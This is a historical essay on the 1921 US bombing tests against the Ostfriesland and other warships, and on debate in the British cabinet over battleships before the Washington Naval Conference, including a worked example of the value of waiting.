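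The flyers were to begin with light bombs against the cruiser and the battleship, and observers were to go aboard between attacks. The Navy ruled out torpedoes, although Mitchell asked for them more than once. The Army secured the right to at least two hits with its largest bomb. Mitchell also asked whether a bomb that burst in the water beside the ship would count as a hit, and Kurtz left that to the observers. In practice it did not count, so pilots could aim for the water and keep dropping bombs without using up their two hits.

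The choice of site caused lasting resentment. According to the minutes, Mitchell proposed a place with 100 fathoms of water, some 30 miles off Cape Hatteras, while the Navy wanted the 50-fathom line about 60 miles out. A naval officer objected that Hatteras would require a second air base, and Johnson added that 100 fathoms was too deep to anchor the targets. Air Force Magazine, by contrast, holds that the Navy made the tests as difficult as possible for Mitchell by insisting on at least 100 fathoms and rejecting two suitable places close to shore. The distance meant a two-hour round trip for the Army's bombers from Langley Field in Virginia, but the Navy stationed destroyers every seven miles along the route to point the way and pick up anyone who came down in the sea.

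### From the submarine to the cruiser

*The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), an article published that October, gives the number of bombs in each attack. The table follows its figures except for the weight of the bombs dropped on the morning of 21 July, which the article gives as "100-pound" and other accounts put at 1,000 or 1,100 pounds.

| Date (1921) | Target | Bombs dropped | Weight of each (lb) | Direct hits | Result |
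|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | Submarine U-117 | 12 | 163 | 2 | Sank in 12 minutes |
| 29 June | Old battleship Iowa, moving | 80 | Dummies | 2 | Test of search and aim only |
| 13 July | Destroyer G-102 | 44 | 25 | 21 | Afloat |
| | | 44 | 300 | 3 | Sank |
| 18 July | Light cruiser Frankfurt | 24 | 250 | 5 | Afloat |
| | | 29 | 500 | 2 | Afloat |
| | | 7 | 520 | 3 | Afloat |
| | | 14 | 600 | 2 | Sank |
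| 20 July | Battleship Ostfriesland | 33 | 250 | 8 | Little damage from hits |
| | | 8 | 550 | 4 | Little damage from hits |
| | | 11 | 600 | 1 | Hole in the forecastle; leaks below water |
| 21 July | Battleship Ostfriesland | 5 | 1,000 | 3 | No vital damage from hits; flooding continued |
| | | 7 | 2,000 | 0 | Sank |

Three Navy aircraft disposed of the U-117 with anti-submarine bombs, and Johnson saw no need for anything heavier against a submarine.

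The Navy did not care what happened to the destroyer G-102, so it let Mitchell attack it much as he liked, with bombs of up to 300 pounds. He first sent in fighters at about 200 feet, carrying small bombs meant to kill the gun crews, and then twin-engined Martin bombers. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 2* (2019) points out that the fighters would have been easy targets for live gunners, and says the whole attack lasted just over an hour.

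The Frankfurt was a harder target. None of the Navy's 250-pound bombs that hit it exploded. Observers found that bombs of about this size, when they did explode, caused damage within about 30 feet, but that one fairly heavy deck would stop the blast. Late in the day Army bombers arrived with 600-pound bombs and hit the cruiser twice. The Navy had expected to finish it off with gunfire, but then a bomb fell into the water alongside, and when the spray cleared the ship was visibly settling.

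### Two days off the Virginia Capes

The Ostfriesland was a dreadnought of about 23,000 tons that had fought at Jutland. It struck a mine on the way home but was fit for service again two months later. Its hull had many watertight compartments. The night before the attack, naval officers told the *New York Times* that the flyers would never sink it.

Rain and rough seas delayed the start on 20 July until about noon. The Navy had planned to begin with armour-piercing bombs made from 14-inch shells, but the clouds were too low for the bombs to gain enough speed to pierce a deck, so it cancelled that trial and moved on to ordinary bombs. Navy and Marine aircraft dropped 33 light bombs. The Army's bombers then arrived early, while the inspectors were still on board, and had to circle for 47 minutes. Air Force Magazine says they had taken off nine minutes early, while Naval Gazing says half an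 hour.

By evening, aircraft had dropped 52 bombs and scored 13 hits, and the ship looked sound. A 600-pound bomb had made a hole in the forecastle and disabled two ammunition hoists. A *Washington Post* reporter wrote that senior naval officers on the observers' ship "sniggered cheerfully". But bombs that fell close to the ship had started leaks in several compartments below the waterline.

Nobody was aboard to pump out the water, and by morning the Ostfriesland was three feet down by the stern and listing five degrees, with its engine and boiler rooms partly flooded. Naval Gazing, drawing mainly on a book on Mitchell's quarrel with the Navy, adds that a tug's crew had searched the ship for souvenirs and left most of the watertight doors open, and that some valves had sprung during the tow. It argues that any competent crew could have contained the first day's damage and, less convincingly,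 would most likely have survived the second day too.

On 21 July the Army attacked with 1,000-pound bombs. Johnson counted five bombs and three hits. The rules required the attack to stop after the first hit, but according to Naval Gazing the Army's pilots ignored the cease-fire signals and scored two more. Air Force Magazine mentions only one hit and says the Navy halted the test and sent the bombers home with nine bombs unused. The hits did no vital damage. By noon the stern was five feet down and the bow one foot.

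The two accounts also differ on the last attack. In Air Force Magazine's version, Johnson changed the rules as the pilots waited to take off, and told them to bring no more than three of the 2,000-pound bombs. Naval Gazing describes a standing plan for the Navy to drop three such bombs and the Army to drop three more afterwards. Mitchell sent eight aircraft, one of which turned back, and signalled that they would continue until they had made the two hits the Army was allowed. They would have taken a long time to reach two hits, because he had ordered them to aim for the water beside the ship.

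The first of seven 2,000-pound bombs fell at 12:18. Three burst close enough to seriously damage the hull, and the worst went off under the port side near the stern, throwing up water on both sides of the ship. The Ostfriesland listed heavily, rolled over and sank by the stern at 12:40.

Johnson's figures come to 64 bombs and 16 hits over the two days, while the General Board later gave 69 bombs and the same number of hits. The Navy's chronology, HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, lists 52 bombs on the first day and eleven heavy ones on the second. Orr (2021), in *100 Years Later*, counts six bombs in the final attack, while Air Force Magazine includes a seventh that fell after the ship had gone. Accounts of how long the sinking took also varied. The headline in Aviation Week (1921) gave fourteen minutes, and by 1935 a speaker in the House of Commons had given the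 impression that it took three. According to *Naval Warfare*, a newspaper report, Sir Bolton Eyres-Monsell, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, replied that these were the last three minutes of a two-day experiment.

### Why the misses sank it

The last seven bombs sank the ship without hitting it directly, after sixteen direct hits had failed to endanger it. Johnson explained that an explosion on an open deck loses most of its force to the air, which gives way easily. Water is much heavier and hardly compresses. A bomb with a delayed fuse that lands beside a ship bursts underwater and is in effect a mine of the same size. The water carries the shock to the hull, and the expanding gas drives more water against it. The blow also lands below the armour belt, where the plating is thinner.

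Neither Mitchell nor Johnson was surprised. Earlier that year, during target practice, a live 100-pound bomb had fallen near the minesweeper Sandpiper, and the shock had travelled up its water pipes and damaged the condenser. When Johnson told Mitchell the story, they agreed that near misses would probably do more damage to the German ships than hits.

To do comparable damage from above, a bomb has to pass through the armoured deck before it explodes. It needs a thick, heavy case, which leaves less room for explosive, and high speed, which it gains by falling a long way. Johnson estimated that a well-shaped 1,000-pound bomb dropped from 4,000 feet would strike at about 500 feet per second, and would have to fall from 30,000 or 40,000 feet to reach its maximum of about 1,100. Most of the bombers off Virginia flew at 2,000 feet or lower. None of their bombs got through an armoured deck, and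 because the armour-piercing trial was cancelled, nobody learned what would happen if one did.

### What an anchored ship could not show

The officers who observed the tests listed most of the objections themselves. All the ships except the Iowa had been at anchor, with no crew to repair damage and no anti-aircraft fire or fighters to protect them. Destroyers had marked the bombers' route, the bombers flew very low, and the weather was ideal or the Navy waited until it was.

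Most of these conditions helped the bombers, but some did not. Mitchell complained that his men could not use all their weapons, and that in battle a ship full of fuel and ammunition would suffer further explosions. The pauses for inspection protected the ship from a concentrated attack, but they also allowed water to enter it for a whole night.

The only test against a moving ship took place on 29 June. The Navy fitted the old battleship Iowa with radio control and sent it towards a 220-mile stretch of coast, 50 to 100 miles out. Aircraft had to find it and attack it with dummy bombs. Mitchell thought the exercise meaningless without live bombs and withheld his aeroplanes, but he lent some airships, one of which found the Iowa within two hours. Thirteen Navy seaplanes then dropped about 80 bombs from 4,000 feet and hit the ship twice, which reassured defenders of the battleship.

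Johnson thought the critics had misread the Iowa test. He calculated that fifteen of the 80 bombs, or 19 per cent, would have hit a ship with the outline of the Ostfriesland. The German ship had about twice the Iowa's deck area, which alone would account for only about four hits. But it was also half as long again, and most of the misses had fallen around the Iowa's bow, apparently because the pilots overestimated its speed, so a longer ship would have been underneath them. Bombers attacking the anchored Ostfriesland from half the height or less hit it with 28 per cent of their bombs, leaving out the last seven. The critics also judged the test by hits, and three weeks after it, close misses sank the Ostfriesland.

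The comparison still favored the bombers, because the Iowa was making only 6 knots. A bomb takes about sixteen seconds to fall 4,000 feet. In that time a ship at 6 knots moves some 160 feet, and a ship at 21 knots about 560, which is more than the length of the Ostfriesland. In a similar test, the British dropped 114 bombs at their old battleship Agamemnon from between 5,000 and 12,000 feet and missed with every one.

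The bombers' other main weakness was range. Johnson accepted that bombers flying from shore could sink ships 100 to 200 miles out. Beyond that they would need aircraft carriers, and the United States had none. Only the lightest aeroplanes could yet land on a carrier, and these could not lift a torpedo or a bomb big enough to do much damage. He concluded that ships more than 200 miles from land would be in no serious danger from the air until heavy bombers could operate from carriers. He thought that even near the coast, a fleet with a few fighters of its own could drive off the slow bombers.

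### Three sets of conclusions

After listing its objections, the observing board said they did not alter the main result. Aircraft had sunk every ship they attacked with live bombs, from the submarine to the battleship, and had done it with bombs alone. The board was convinced that "the airplane is a powerful weapon of offense."

The Joint Army and Navy Board, a committee of senior officers that advised both services, published its own findings on 19 August, which the Navy reprinted in 1926 as *Report of Joint Board on results of aviation and ordnance tests*. According to the extracts in JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021), the board conceded that the bombs had proved superior to the ships' construction, but warned that darkness, fog or bad weather would make it much harder for aircraft to find a target. It considered the aeroplane an added danger to battleships, like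 the submarine, the destroyer and the mine, but held that none of these had made the battleship obsolete. "The battleship is still the backbone of the fleet," it said, and would remain so as long as a country at war needed to move goods and troops safely by sea. According to a cable in the New Zealand Times' *Battleship Supreme* (1921), the board also thought it essential to develop the air services as "vital adjuncts". General John Pershing, the Army's chief of staff, was the only member to sign.

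In Britain, Viscount Curzon, an MP, asked the Admiralty in May 1922 to publish the board's findings as an official paper. Hansard (1922) records that the Admiralty's spokesman, Leo Amery, declined because of the printing cost and offered members typed copies.

Mitchell sent his own report to his superior, General Charles Menoher, who filed it away, but it reached the *New York Times* by mid-September. Mitchell wrote that if the Army had been free to attack as it wished, none of the ships "would have lasted 10 minutes in a serviceable condition". He also argued that bombs could easily destroy even the most modern battleship, and that a large enough air force could defend the country against invasion on its own.

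Of the three, only the observing board kept to what the tests had measured. Mitchell had taken about an hour to sink one small destroyer, even with almost no restrictions on how he attacked it. He could reply that a ship is out of action long before it sinks, but nobody had measured that, since there was no crew aboard and no machinery running. The Ostfriesland was twelve years old, so it was no guide to the most modern battleships. The Joint Board's main claim was about the battleship's job, and no bombing test could confirm or refute it. Dewar had used the same argument against Scott. The Joint Board's statement that the tests had not proved the battleship obsolete was better supported.

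Others drew less careful conclusions. The Press' *Bombs and Battleships* (1921) reported that naval men had told reporters the Ostfriesland would have come through "practically uninjured" under war conditions. On the opposite side, the Shannon News' *Air and Sea Power* (1921) carried a message from Washington that said experts believed it was practically impossible to build a hull that could withstand such explosions, a prediction that could at least be tested.

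### The Washington and the report of 1925

The first follow-up trials had the same weaknesses as the earlier tests. In September 1921 Mitchell's men sank the Alabama, a battleship older than the original Dreadnought. Two years later they bombed two more of that generation, the Virginia and the New Jersey, which were anchored 18 miles off Cape Hatteras, according to NCpedia. Pershing, in a statement he had let the Navy edit, said he hoped nobody would take tests against obsolete ships as conclusive evidence about modern ones.

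In November 1924 the Navy tested explosives against a modern hull, the battleship Washington, which was about three-quarters complete when the naval treaty required the United States to get rid of it. The ship had the latest protection against torpedoes. The General Board described the results in a 1925 report on aircraft and battleships, which Time magazine summarised. The Navy set off three charges under water to imitate near misses by the largest bombs, and two more against the hull to imitate torpedoes. Some of the outer spaces flooded, as they were meant to, but the inner hull did not rupture, and the ship never listed more than five degrees. Candles on the deck stayed alight. With no crew, pumps or repairs, the Washington stayed afloat through a three-day gale, and the Navy finally sank it with fourteen 14-inch shells.

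This is good evidence against the experts of July 1921. A hull could be built to withstand a few such explosions, and the sinking of the Ostfriesland was a poor guide to how a new ship would fare. It is weaker evidence that bombs were harmless, because the Navy chose how many charges to use and where to put them, and did not invite Mitchell even as an observer. An aeroplane also dropped an armour-piercing bomb of about 1,440 pounds, with no explosive in it, on the Washington from 4,000 feet. The deck stopped it, but the General Board admitted that a bomb dropped from higher up might have gone through.

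The board argued that bombers flying high enough to be reasonably safe from anti-aircraft guns would seldom hit, since a bomb takes 28 seconds to fall from 12,000 feet and a 21-knot ship covers almost 1,000 feet in that time. If they flew lower, it said, the guns would shoot them down and their bombs would not pierce the deck. Gunners practicing on cloth targets towed at 4,500 feet had scored at least one direct hit in three-quarters of the trials. After the tests on the Washington, explosions alongside a ship no longer seemed a serious threat. The board concluded that the battleship was "the element of ultimate force in the fleet".

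The argument was sound for bombers that flew straight and level. It left out torpedo aircraft, which fly just above the water and release a weapon that hits the hull below its armour, however thick the deck is. The 1921 rules had kept torpedoes out of the tests, which hurt their reputation on both sides. Johnson later wondered whether bombs might be the better weapon for aircraft, and Mitchell came to think torpedoes inefficient because less of their weight was explosive. Yet soon after the tests, a Navy squadron had used practice torpedoes to attack four battleships steaming at 17 knots, and Johnson recalled that it scored well. In September 1922, according to HistoryCentral, eighteen aircraft launched seventeen torpedoes at the battleship Arkansas while it manoeuvred at full speed.

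A U.S. Naval Institute writer (1925) argued that aircraft could not yet challenge sea power because the oceans were too large for their range, and that navies were putting them aboard carriers to overcome this limit. Another U.S. Naval Institute writer (1928) complained that people still talked of aeroplanes versus surface ships, even though aviation had become an inseparable part of naval operations.

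### The battleship in 1940 and 1941

On the night of 11 November 1940 twenty-one British biplanes from the carrier Illustrious attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto. They torpedoed three battleships, one of which never returned to service. In May 1941 a torpedo from a carrier aircraft jammed the rudder of the German battleship Bismarck in the Atlantic, but it still took the heavy guns of British battleships, which caught up with it the next day, to wreck the ship.

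On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft sank four American battleships at Pearl Harbor and forced a fifth aground. One of the four, the Arizona, blew up when a bomb made from a 16-inch armour-piercing shell, dropped from about 10,000 feet, went through its deck near a magazine. The Navy had meant to try that kind of weapon on the Ostfriesland, but low cloud prevented the test. A sceptic could still have objected that the ships at Pearl Harbor, like the Ostfriesland, were not under way. That objection no longer held three days later, when Japanese aircraft flying from land bases more than 400 miles away sank the new British battleship Prince of Wales and the older battlecruiser Repulse off Malaya, almost entirely with torpedoes. Both ships were under way, fully manned and firing back, though they had no fighters overhead.

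Mitchell was right in July 1921 that aircraft could sink a battleship at anchor. His larger claim, that they could sink any battleship afloat, was some twenty years early, and he was mostly wrong about the method. Johnson wrote in 1959 that, as far as he had heard, no high-flying Japanese bomber ever hit an American warship under way. Dive bombers, torpedo aircraft and suicide pilots did the damage.

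The Navy was right about the accuracy of high-level bombing, and right in 1921 and 1925 that no air force could yet drive a battle fleet from the open ocean. But it mistook the limits of the aircraft of the time for a lasting strength of the battleship. Some of its officers avoided this mistake, including Johnson, who had made his judgement conditional on heavy bombers being unable to fly from carriers. During the 1930s the American and Japanese navies put large numbers of torpedo aircraft and dive bombers aboard their carriers. Battleships went on bombarding coasts and guarding carriers with their anti-aircraft guns until 1945, but carrier aircraft fought the battles that decided the Pacific war.

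The ships Beatty wanted would have been ready in about 1925 and due for replacement in about 1945. He assumed they would stay predominant throughout. That would have been true for roughly the first sixteen years, and Britain was at peace for the first fourteen of those.

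## The view that doubt about the battleship made the limits cheap to accept

In the winter of 1920–21 the British cabinet had to decide whether to pay for new battleships without knowing how long battleships would dominate the sea. Gamble makes the strongest case that this uncertainty shaped what Britain accepted at Washington. He argues that the cabinet disregarded the Admiralty's advice and agreed to limit the navy because it no longer believed that battleships settled naval disputes.

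Gamble concludes that the ministers' loss of faith in the capital ship would not have mattered if the United States had not been building and the Treasury had not been short of money. Since Raymond Buell's account of the conference in 1922, most historians had explained Britain's conduct mainly by its poverty after the war. Gamble had learned a good deal from Stephen Roskill and from Harold and Margaret Sprout, among others, but he thought that they, like the rest, gave the cabinet's doubts too little weight.

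Gamble also tries to show that Britain could have afforded Beatty's ships. The first four would have cost about £38 million, or just under £13 million a year over three years, and the government's budget for 1920–21 exceeded £1,400 million. The navy could have found some of the money by retiring old ships. Gamble concludes that a naval race was unwelcome rather than impossible. His comparison with the whole budget favours his case, since £13 million was about 15 per cent of the navy's own budget and more ships might have followed. Still, if ministers could choose whether to build, their opinion of the battleship mattered to the decision.

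Gamble worked mainly from cabinet and Admiralty records in London. The most important for his argument come from a government inquiry into the capital ship. The inquiry's report and proceedings make up The National Archives' *Capital Ship in the Navy*, and some of its evidence survives among Beatty's papers, in the National Maritime Museum's *Further papers on Capital ship versus submarine*. The cabinet minutes were less useful because they often recorded a decision with only a brief summary of the discussion. Gamble had not seen the private papers of the prime minister, David Lloyd George, who preferred to argue aloud anyway. A thesis about what ministers believed therefore has to rest largely on what they said in meetings, their telegrams to Washington and other people's diaries.

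### Why Lloyd George wanted an inquiry

In August 1920 the Admiralty told the cabinet that the programme Beatty wanted would cost £84.5 million, but ministers took little notice. By the time it asked again in November, Austen Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, was complaining that the armed services would not keep to their spending targets. He warned that a building competition with the United States would end all hope of cutting the navy's budget. On 29 November the cabinet's Finance Committee asked the Treasury for a plan to cut the services' combined £255 million by at least £100 million.

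Lloyd George brought his idea for an inquiry to the same committee on 7 December, with nobody on it representing the armed services. He questioned whether the war had borne out the navy's claims for the capital ship, and proposed that the government study the merits of big and small ships before it began a large programme. He thought this would satisfy the public if the government also reaffirmed the one-power standard. He also thought the Americans would probably put off their own building until they saw what Britain did. Archibald Hurd, the naval correspondent of the *Daily Telegraph*, had made a similar proposal to Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, and had also suggested that an inquiry might slow the American and Japanese programmes.

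The full cabinet agreed the next day and postponed any decision on new ships. That day an MP asked what the government was doing about naval construction. According to Hansard (1920), the Admiralty's spokesman replied that the Chancellor of the Exchequer would announce the cabinet's general view. On 13 December Lloyd George told the House of Commons that the Committee of Imperial Defence, the cabinet's forum for strategic planning, was beginning to investigate the navy's future need for capital ships, according to the Hawera & Normanby Star's *British Navy* (1920).

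Lloyd George, the prime minister, did not have an open mind. On 20 December Hankey wrote in his diary that Lloyd George "wants to be able to prove that the Capital Ship is doomed", though Hankey himself thought the Admiralty's latest arguments unanswerable. Within two days Lloyd George told the newspaper owner Lord Riddell that it would be a great mistake for the country to start a big shipbuilding programme then. On 23 December he told the Committee of Imperial Defence that it must hear from men who favoured the "little ship".

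He appointed a subcommittee of six on 29 December, chaired by Andrew Bonar Law, the Leader of the House of Commons. Bonar Law, Sir Eric Geddes and Sir Robert Horne cared most about economy. Geddes, the minister of transport, had been First Lord of the Admiralty during the submarine campaign, and Horne was president of the Board of Trade. The other three were Beatty, Long (now First Lord) and Churchill (then minister for war and air). According to Hansard (1921), Bonar Law told the Commons that the subcommittee was to consider the capital ship in the light of modern science and the experience of the war.

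Gamble thinks the committee favoured the economisers, though it looked evenly balanced. Bonar Law, who would draft the report, had little interest in defence and distrusted Churchill. Long was too ill to attend most of the meetings, so Beatty had to argue the navy's case almost alone. According to Papers Past's *Naval Problems*, the *Daily Chronicle* announced in January that the committee had decided against big ships, though it was still taking evidence.

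### What the witnesses told the committee

The committee heard fourteen witnesses. Beatty, who sat on the committee, helped choose them and supplied five Admiralty papers. To answer the submarine enthusiasts, he called Captain Max Horton, who had commanded submarines successfully throughout the war. Horton said the newspapers had exaggerated the damage submarines would do in wartime and did not appreciate how hard it was to bring them into action.

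Rear-Admiral Roger Keyes, who had commanded the Dover Patrol, said that the navy had overcome the submarine by the end of the war, and he credited mines more than convoy. Geddes told the committee that he was amazed at this. He said that the navy had only held submarines up for a time in the spring of 1918, and that submarines had been growing more dangerous again in the last months of the war.

Bonar Law then asked Keyes about a war with the United States. Keyes said he would take the capital ships to Bermuda. Bonar Law asked whether they could keep the trade route to Canada open, even if Britain had as many battleships as the Americans. Keyes admitted that they could not always do so, though they could escort a large convoy. Bonar Law replied that Britain would then lose the war and, for the time being, Canada. He also asked whether smaller ships, aircraft and submarines could threaten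 American trade just as well. This was Hall's objection from the newspapers, that battleships did not protect trade, and Keyes had no good answer to it.

The airmen disagreed about how soon aircraft would matter. Sir Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed only that if Britain concentrated on developing aircraft, the capital ship would become "an insurance for which we cannot afford to pay the premiums". Major-General Sir Frederick Sykes, who had retired, said that all warships would soon be obsolete and that new inventions might make the battleships useless by the time the yards had finished them. Rear-Admiral Charles de Bartolomé, who had been Third Sea Lord in the war and had also retired, thought the new technologies so promising that Britain would do well to defer building capital ships.

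Chatfield answered for the Admiralty that aircraft would have trouble finding a fleet at sea and gathering in sufficient numbers to attack it. He added that bombers small enough to fly from ships could not carry much, and that their bombs would explode before getting through the armour. Horne was not persuaded. He rightly saw the torpedo as the weapon to use against a capital ship, and predicted that ten or fifteen torpedo aircraft attacking together would defeat one like the Hood.

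The committee never heard from Sir Eustace Tennyson D'Eyncourt, the navy's chief designer, who could have told it how well bulges had worked in the war. Gamble suspects that Beatty was too sure of his case to see the need, or that he did not want questions about the cost of docks wide enough for the new ships.

Rear-Admiral Herbert Richmond, by then president of the naval college at Greenwich, was the hardest witness to place on either side. He told the committee that the capital ship was still the basis of sea power and that submarines could not seriously interfere with it in open water. But he said that Britain's position depended on restoring its credit and trade. He argued that big ships would be useless if the country could not also afford the cruisers, small craft and bases they relied on. He wanted to protect research funding, and thought that a much smaller battleship might do the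 job more efficiently.

The question had already annoyed Richmond in November, when Beatty asked him for arguments in favour of battleships. He wrote in his diary that Beatty should find out what was right instead of setting out to prove a case. In December, without telling his superiors, he gave his views to Hankey to pass to Lloyd George. His evidence was awkward for Beatty because Richmond believed in the battleship but still advised against building any.

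### Three against three

The committee reported in early March 1921 but could not agree, so it printed Bonar Law's and Beatty's conclusions on facing pages. Beatty, supported by Churchill and Long, held that the capital ship was still the material basis of sea power. He thought Britain had to lay some down without delay if it meant to keep to the one-power standard.

Bonar Law, Geddes and Horne found "no evidence adequate to support the contention that the capital ship is obsolete". But they questioned whether it was wise to decide on such big and expensive ships at that time, and they drew particular attention to the evidence of Richmond and de Bartolomé, who had both advised against building. All six members agreed that Britain would need a naval base at Singapore for a war with Japan, which suggests that they still expected to have a battle fleet to send there.

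Gamble concedes that the reports slightly strengthened the Admiralty, since no witness had described a convincing alternative to a fleet of capital ships. Yet he also says that the committee's conclusions demonstrated the government's loss of confidence. This is true only in the limited sense that ministers were no longer sure enough of the battleship to pay years in advance. The sceptics' own report supports that reading well, but it contradicts the idea that ministers thought the battleship obsolete.

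The government's next steps fit the second meaning better. On 17 March the Admiralty's spokesman told the Commons that it proposed to lay down four improved Hoods in the coming year. According to The Spectator (1921), the former prime minister H. H. Asquith agreed that the capital ship was still essential. Lloyd George had allowed the starting funds only on condition that the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Empire, contributed, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website. The Dominions promised nothing from their own budgets, but the cabinet authorised the ships in July anyway.

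In public, ministers defended the battleship. Papers Past's *Britain's Navy* records that Leo Amery, introducing the estimates on 3 August, said the four ships were replacements for obsolete ones and not a challenge to anybody. Papers Past's *Naval Estimates* reports that the Commons heard in the debate that the capital ship remained "the pivot of naval warfare". Ministers were asking for money, so these statements are weak evidence of whether they had private doubts. But they were also in no hurry to spend the money. Hansard (1921) shows that the designs were still not ready for builders to bid on at the end of May, and that Amery assured MPs the Admiralty had incurred only a very small preliminary expense.

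### The value of waiting

The sceptics' position makes sense as a judgement about timing, like Borah's case for a six-month pause. Suppose a government can build now, or wait and buy the ships later only if they prove decisive. Let p be the chance that the battleship stays decisive, C the cost of the programme, V what the ships would still be worth if something superseded them, and L the harm from waiting while rivals build.

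If the battleship stays decisive, the government buys the ships in either case and pays C in either case, so it saves nothing by waiting. If something supersedes the battleship, a government that has already built has paid C for ships worth only V. It is worse off by C − V than a government that waited, and the chance of this is 1 − p. Subtracting the harm done in the meantime gives:

Gain from waiting over building now = (1 − p)(C − V) − L

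In this example, C is the £84.5 million for the Admiralty's 1920 programme, which would have paid for eight capital ships, a minelayer, work on aircraft carriers, a floating dock and the completion of some smaller vessels. Gamble gives no contemporary estimate of V or p, so their values here are invented. If superseded ships would still be worth £20 million (V), building too early would waste £64.5 million. Before subtracting L, the gain from waiting is then £32.25 million if the battleship has an even chance of staying decisive (p = 0.5), and £6.45 million if the chance is nine in ten (p = 0.9).

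A government could therefore gain by waiting even if it thought the battleship would probably last, provided that L was small, but in early 1921 L was not small. On 2 March, according to Hansard (1921), the Admiralty's spokesman gave the Commons a bleaker forecast than the cabinet had seen in November. By 1925 the United States would have eighteen capital ships embodying the lessons of the war, Japan would have eleven, and Britain would still have only one. If Britain alone waited and the battleship proved decisive, Britain would be badly behind, and a new capital ship took about three years to build.

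Hughes's proposal brought the largest part of L close to zero, because Britain would not fall behind by waiting if nobody built. Ministers had hoped for something like this. In February, Bonar Law had told the Commons that it would be premature to discuss approaching the other powers until the new American government had taken office (Hansard, 1921).

The same reasoning resolves an apparent contradiction in the cabinet's behaviour. Gamble uses the cabinet's approval of four ships in July 1921 to show that Britain could have afforded them. But the approval fits poorly with the rest of his thesis, because a cabinet that had given up on the battleship would hardly have ordered four. If ministers thought the battleship uncertain but possibly decisive, they could sensibly order ships in July, when the Americans were building, and give them up in November, when the Americans offered to stop, without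 changing their minds about the battleship.

A holiday in capital ship building would still have had some disadvantages for Britain even if other powers observed it too. Beatty warned in December 1920 that Britain was losing its capacity to make armour plate. One armament works near Manchester had closed, and another company had taken an order from the Japanese government. A year later he calculated that a ten-year holiday, with a rush of replacements at the end, would cost £20 million more than building slowly and steadily. He added another £20 million for unemployment relief.

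Beatty was comparing ways of replacing the whole fleet, not the 1920 programme, so his figures fit the example only roughly, but they give some idea of the scale. If L is £20 million, waiting pays only when p is below about 0.69, and if L is £40 million, only when p is below about 0.38. A minister who accepted Beatty's estimates would have needed serious doubts about the battleship to prefer the holiday. But Gamble found no sign that the cabinet took notice of his estimates. Ministers had already observed that Britain need not replace its ships as fast as the American plan allowed, which would avoid much of the rush.

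A better objection came from the Admiralty's staff, who feared that designers would stop improving the capital ship during the holiday while aircraft and submarines kept developing, so the battleship would lose much of its value by comparison. The formula treats p as fixed and assumes that the government discovers it by waiting. If the Admiralty was right, the holiday itself would lower p, and ministers might confirm their doubts by acting on them.

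### The cabinet's instructions to Balfour

Gamble's best evidence from the conference is the dispute over the ten-year holiday in new building. Beatty accepted the cuts in existing fleets but opposed the holiday. He pointed out that five years without such orders had already almost ruined the armament firms. After consulting the manufacturers, the Admiralty recommended a steady programme of two ships every three years. Balfour and the rest of the delegation at first agreed with the admirals.

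On 15 November, three days after Hughes's speech, Lloyd George cabled that the great merit of the holiday was that all capital-ship building would stop for ten years. He would rather pay subsidies to keep the yards and factories open than spoil the effect on world peace by building new battleships, and he did not want Britain to take the lead in proposing such building.

In the same message Lloyd George described the British and American battle fleets as "powerful, costly, but obsolescent". Gamble takes this as a sign that the prime minister had lost his faith in the battleship. But Lloyd George was writing about fleets designed almost entirely before Jutland, and he added that these ships would be at greater risk from submarines than the new ones Britain had planned. He also argued that a freeze would stop better capital ships from making the existing ones obsolete, which shows that he still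 measured battleships against other battleships.

Two later messages support Gamble's view more strongly. On 24 November Lloyd George told Balfour that British capital ships were becoming obsolete in their ability to resist submarines and aircraft. In early December he relayed the decision to accept the holiday despite the Admiralty's objections. He came very close to making the argument for waiting when he wrote in that message that within ten years "the march of science" might make it impossible to build a capital ship that could withstand attack.

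The cabinet became impatient when American newspapers reported that British naval experts had been telling the Americans the holiday would not work. On 10 December it told Balfour in Curzon's name that Britain ought to accept "the ten years' absolute naval holiday" as its definite policy. The cabinet all but accused the admirals on both sides of conspiring to frustrate their governments, which Beatty denied in writing. Balfour explained that an American minister had already noticed the difficulties himself, but he then stopped trying to change the cabinet's mind.

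Gamble also relies on two other sets of instructions. The cabinet repeatedly told Balfour to seek the abolition of the submarine, which the other powers refused, and it would not accept limits on auxiliary vessels while submarines remained. The Committee of Imperial Defence said that Britain needed cruisers in proportion to the length of its sea routes, whatever other navies had, and wanted complete freedom to build anti-submarine craft. Gamble concludes that ministers worried more about losing their merchant ships than about losing a fleet action.

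They probably did, but these instructions are weak evidence of doubt about the battleship. In its first paper on Hughes's plan, written the day after his speech, the Admiralty's own team at Washington had also favoured abolishing submarines and leaving cruisers that protected trade out of any limit. Beatty believed firmly in the battleship and could agree with both positions. The ministers and the admirals disagreed seriously only about the holiday.

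### Whether Lloyd George doubted the ship or wanted to save money

Considerable evidence suggests that saving money was the main concern. Lloyd George proposed the inquiry to a finance committee during a search for cuts. Hankey wrote that he wanted to prove that the capital ship was doomed, so he probably had another reason for wanting that conclusion. He spoke of "small ships" and "lesser craft" without committing to a particular weapon. Before the delegation left for Washington, the Committee of Imperial Defence defined the aim as the largest cut in arms spending that would keep the Empire safe.

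However, a minister who cared only about saving money should have welcomed limits on cruisers and destroyers too, but Lloyd George insisted on being free to build them if the French and Italians went on building submarines. He had been prime minister in 1917, when Jellicoe told him that Britain's mastery of the surface was quite useless if submarines could cut its lines of communication. He surely did fear for British trade. How much he was willing to spend on protecting it is less clear, because keeping the right to build destroyers cost nothing unless Britain ordered some.

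He probably began by looking for a reason not to spend the money, and found one he could half believe. His wish to save money and his doubt about battleships would have strengthened each other. The formula multiplies the chance of wasting the money by the amount wasted, so the same doubt matters more when the ships cost more. A rich government might have built the eight ships and accepted the loss if they turned out to be a mistake.

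Churchill's conduct is harder for Gamble to explain. In the committee he sided with Beatty and said the Admiralty had made an overwhelming case for the capital ship. On 26 February he wrote to Balfour in favour of building four capital ships a year for four or five years. Yet Gamble notes, following Roskill, that Churchill wrote the first draft of the 10 December telegram demanding the holiday. He could have supported the holiday without losing any faith in the ship.

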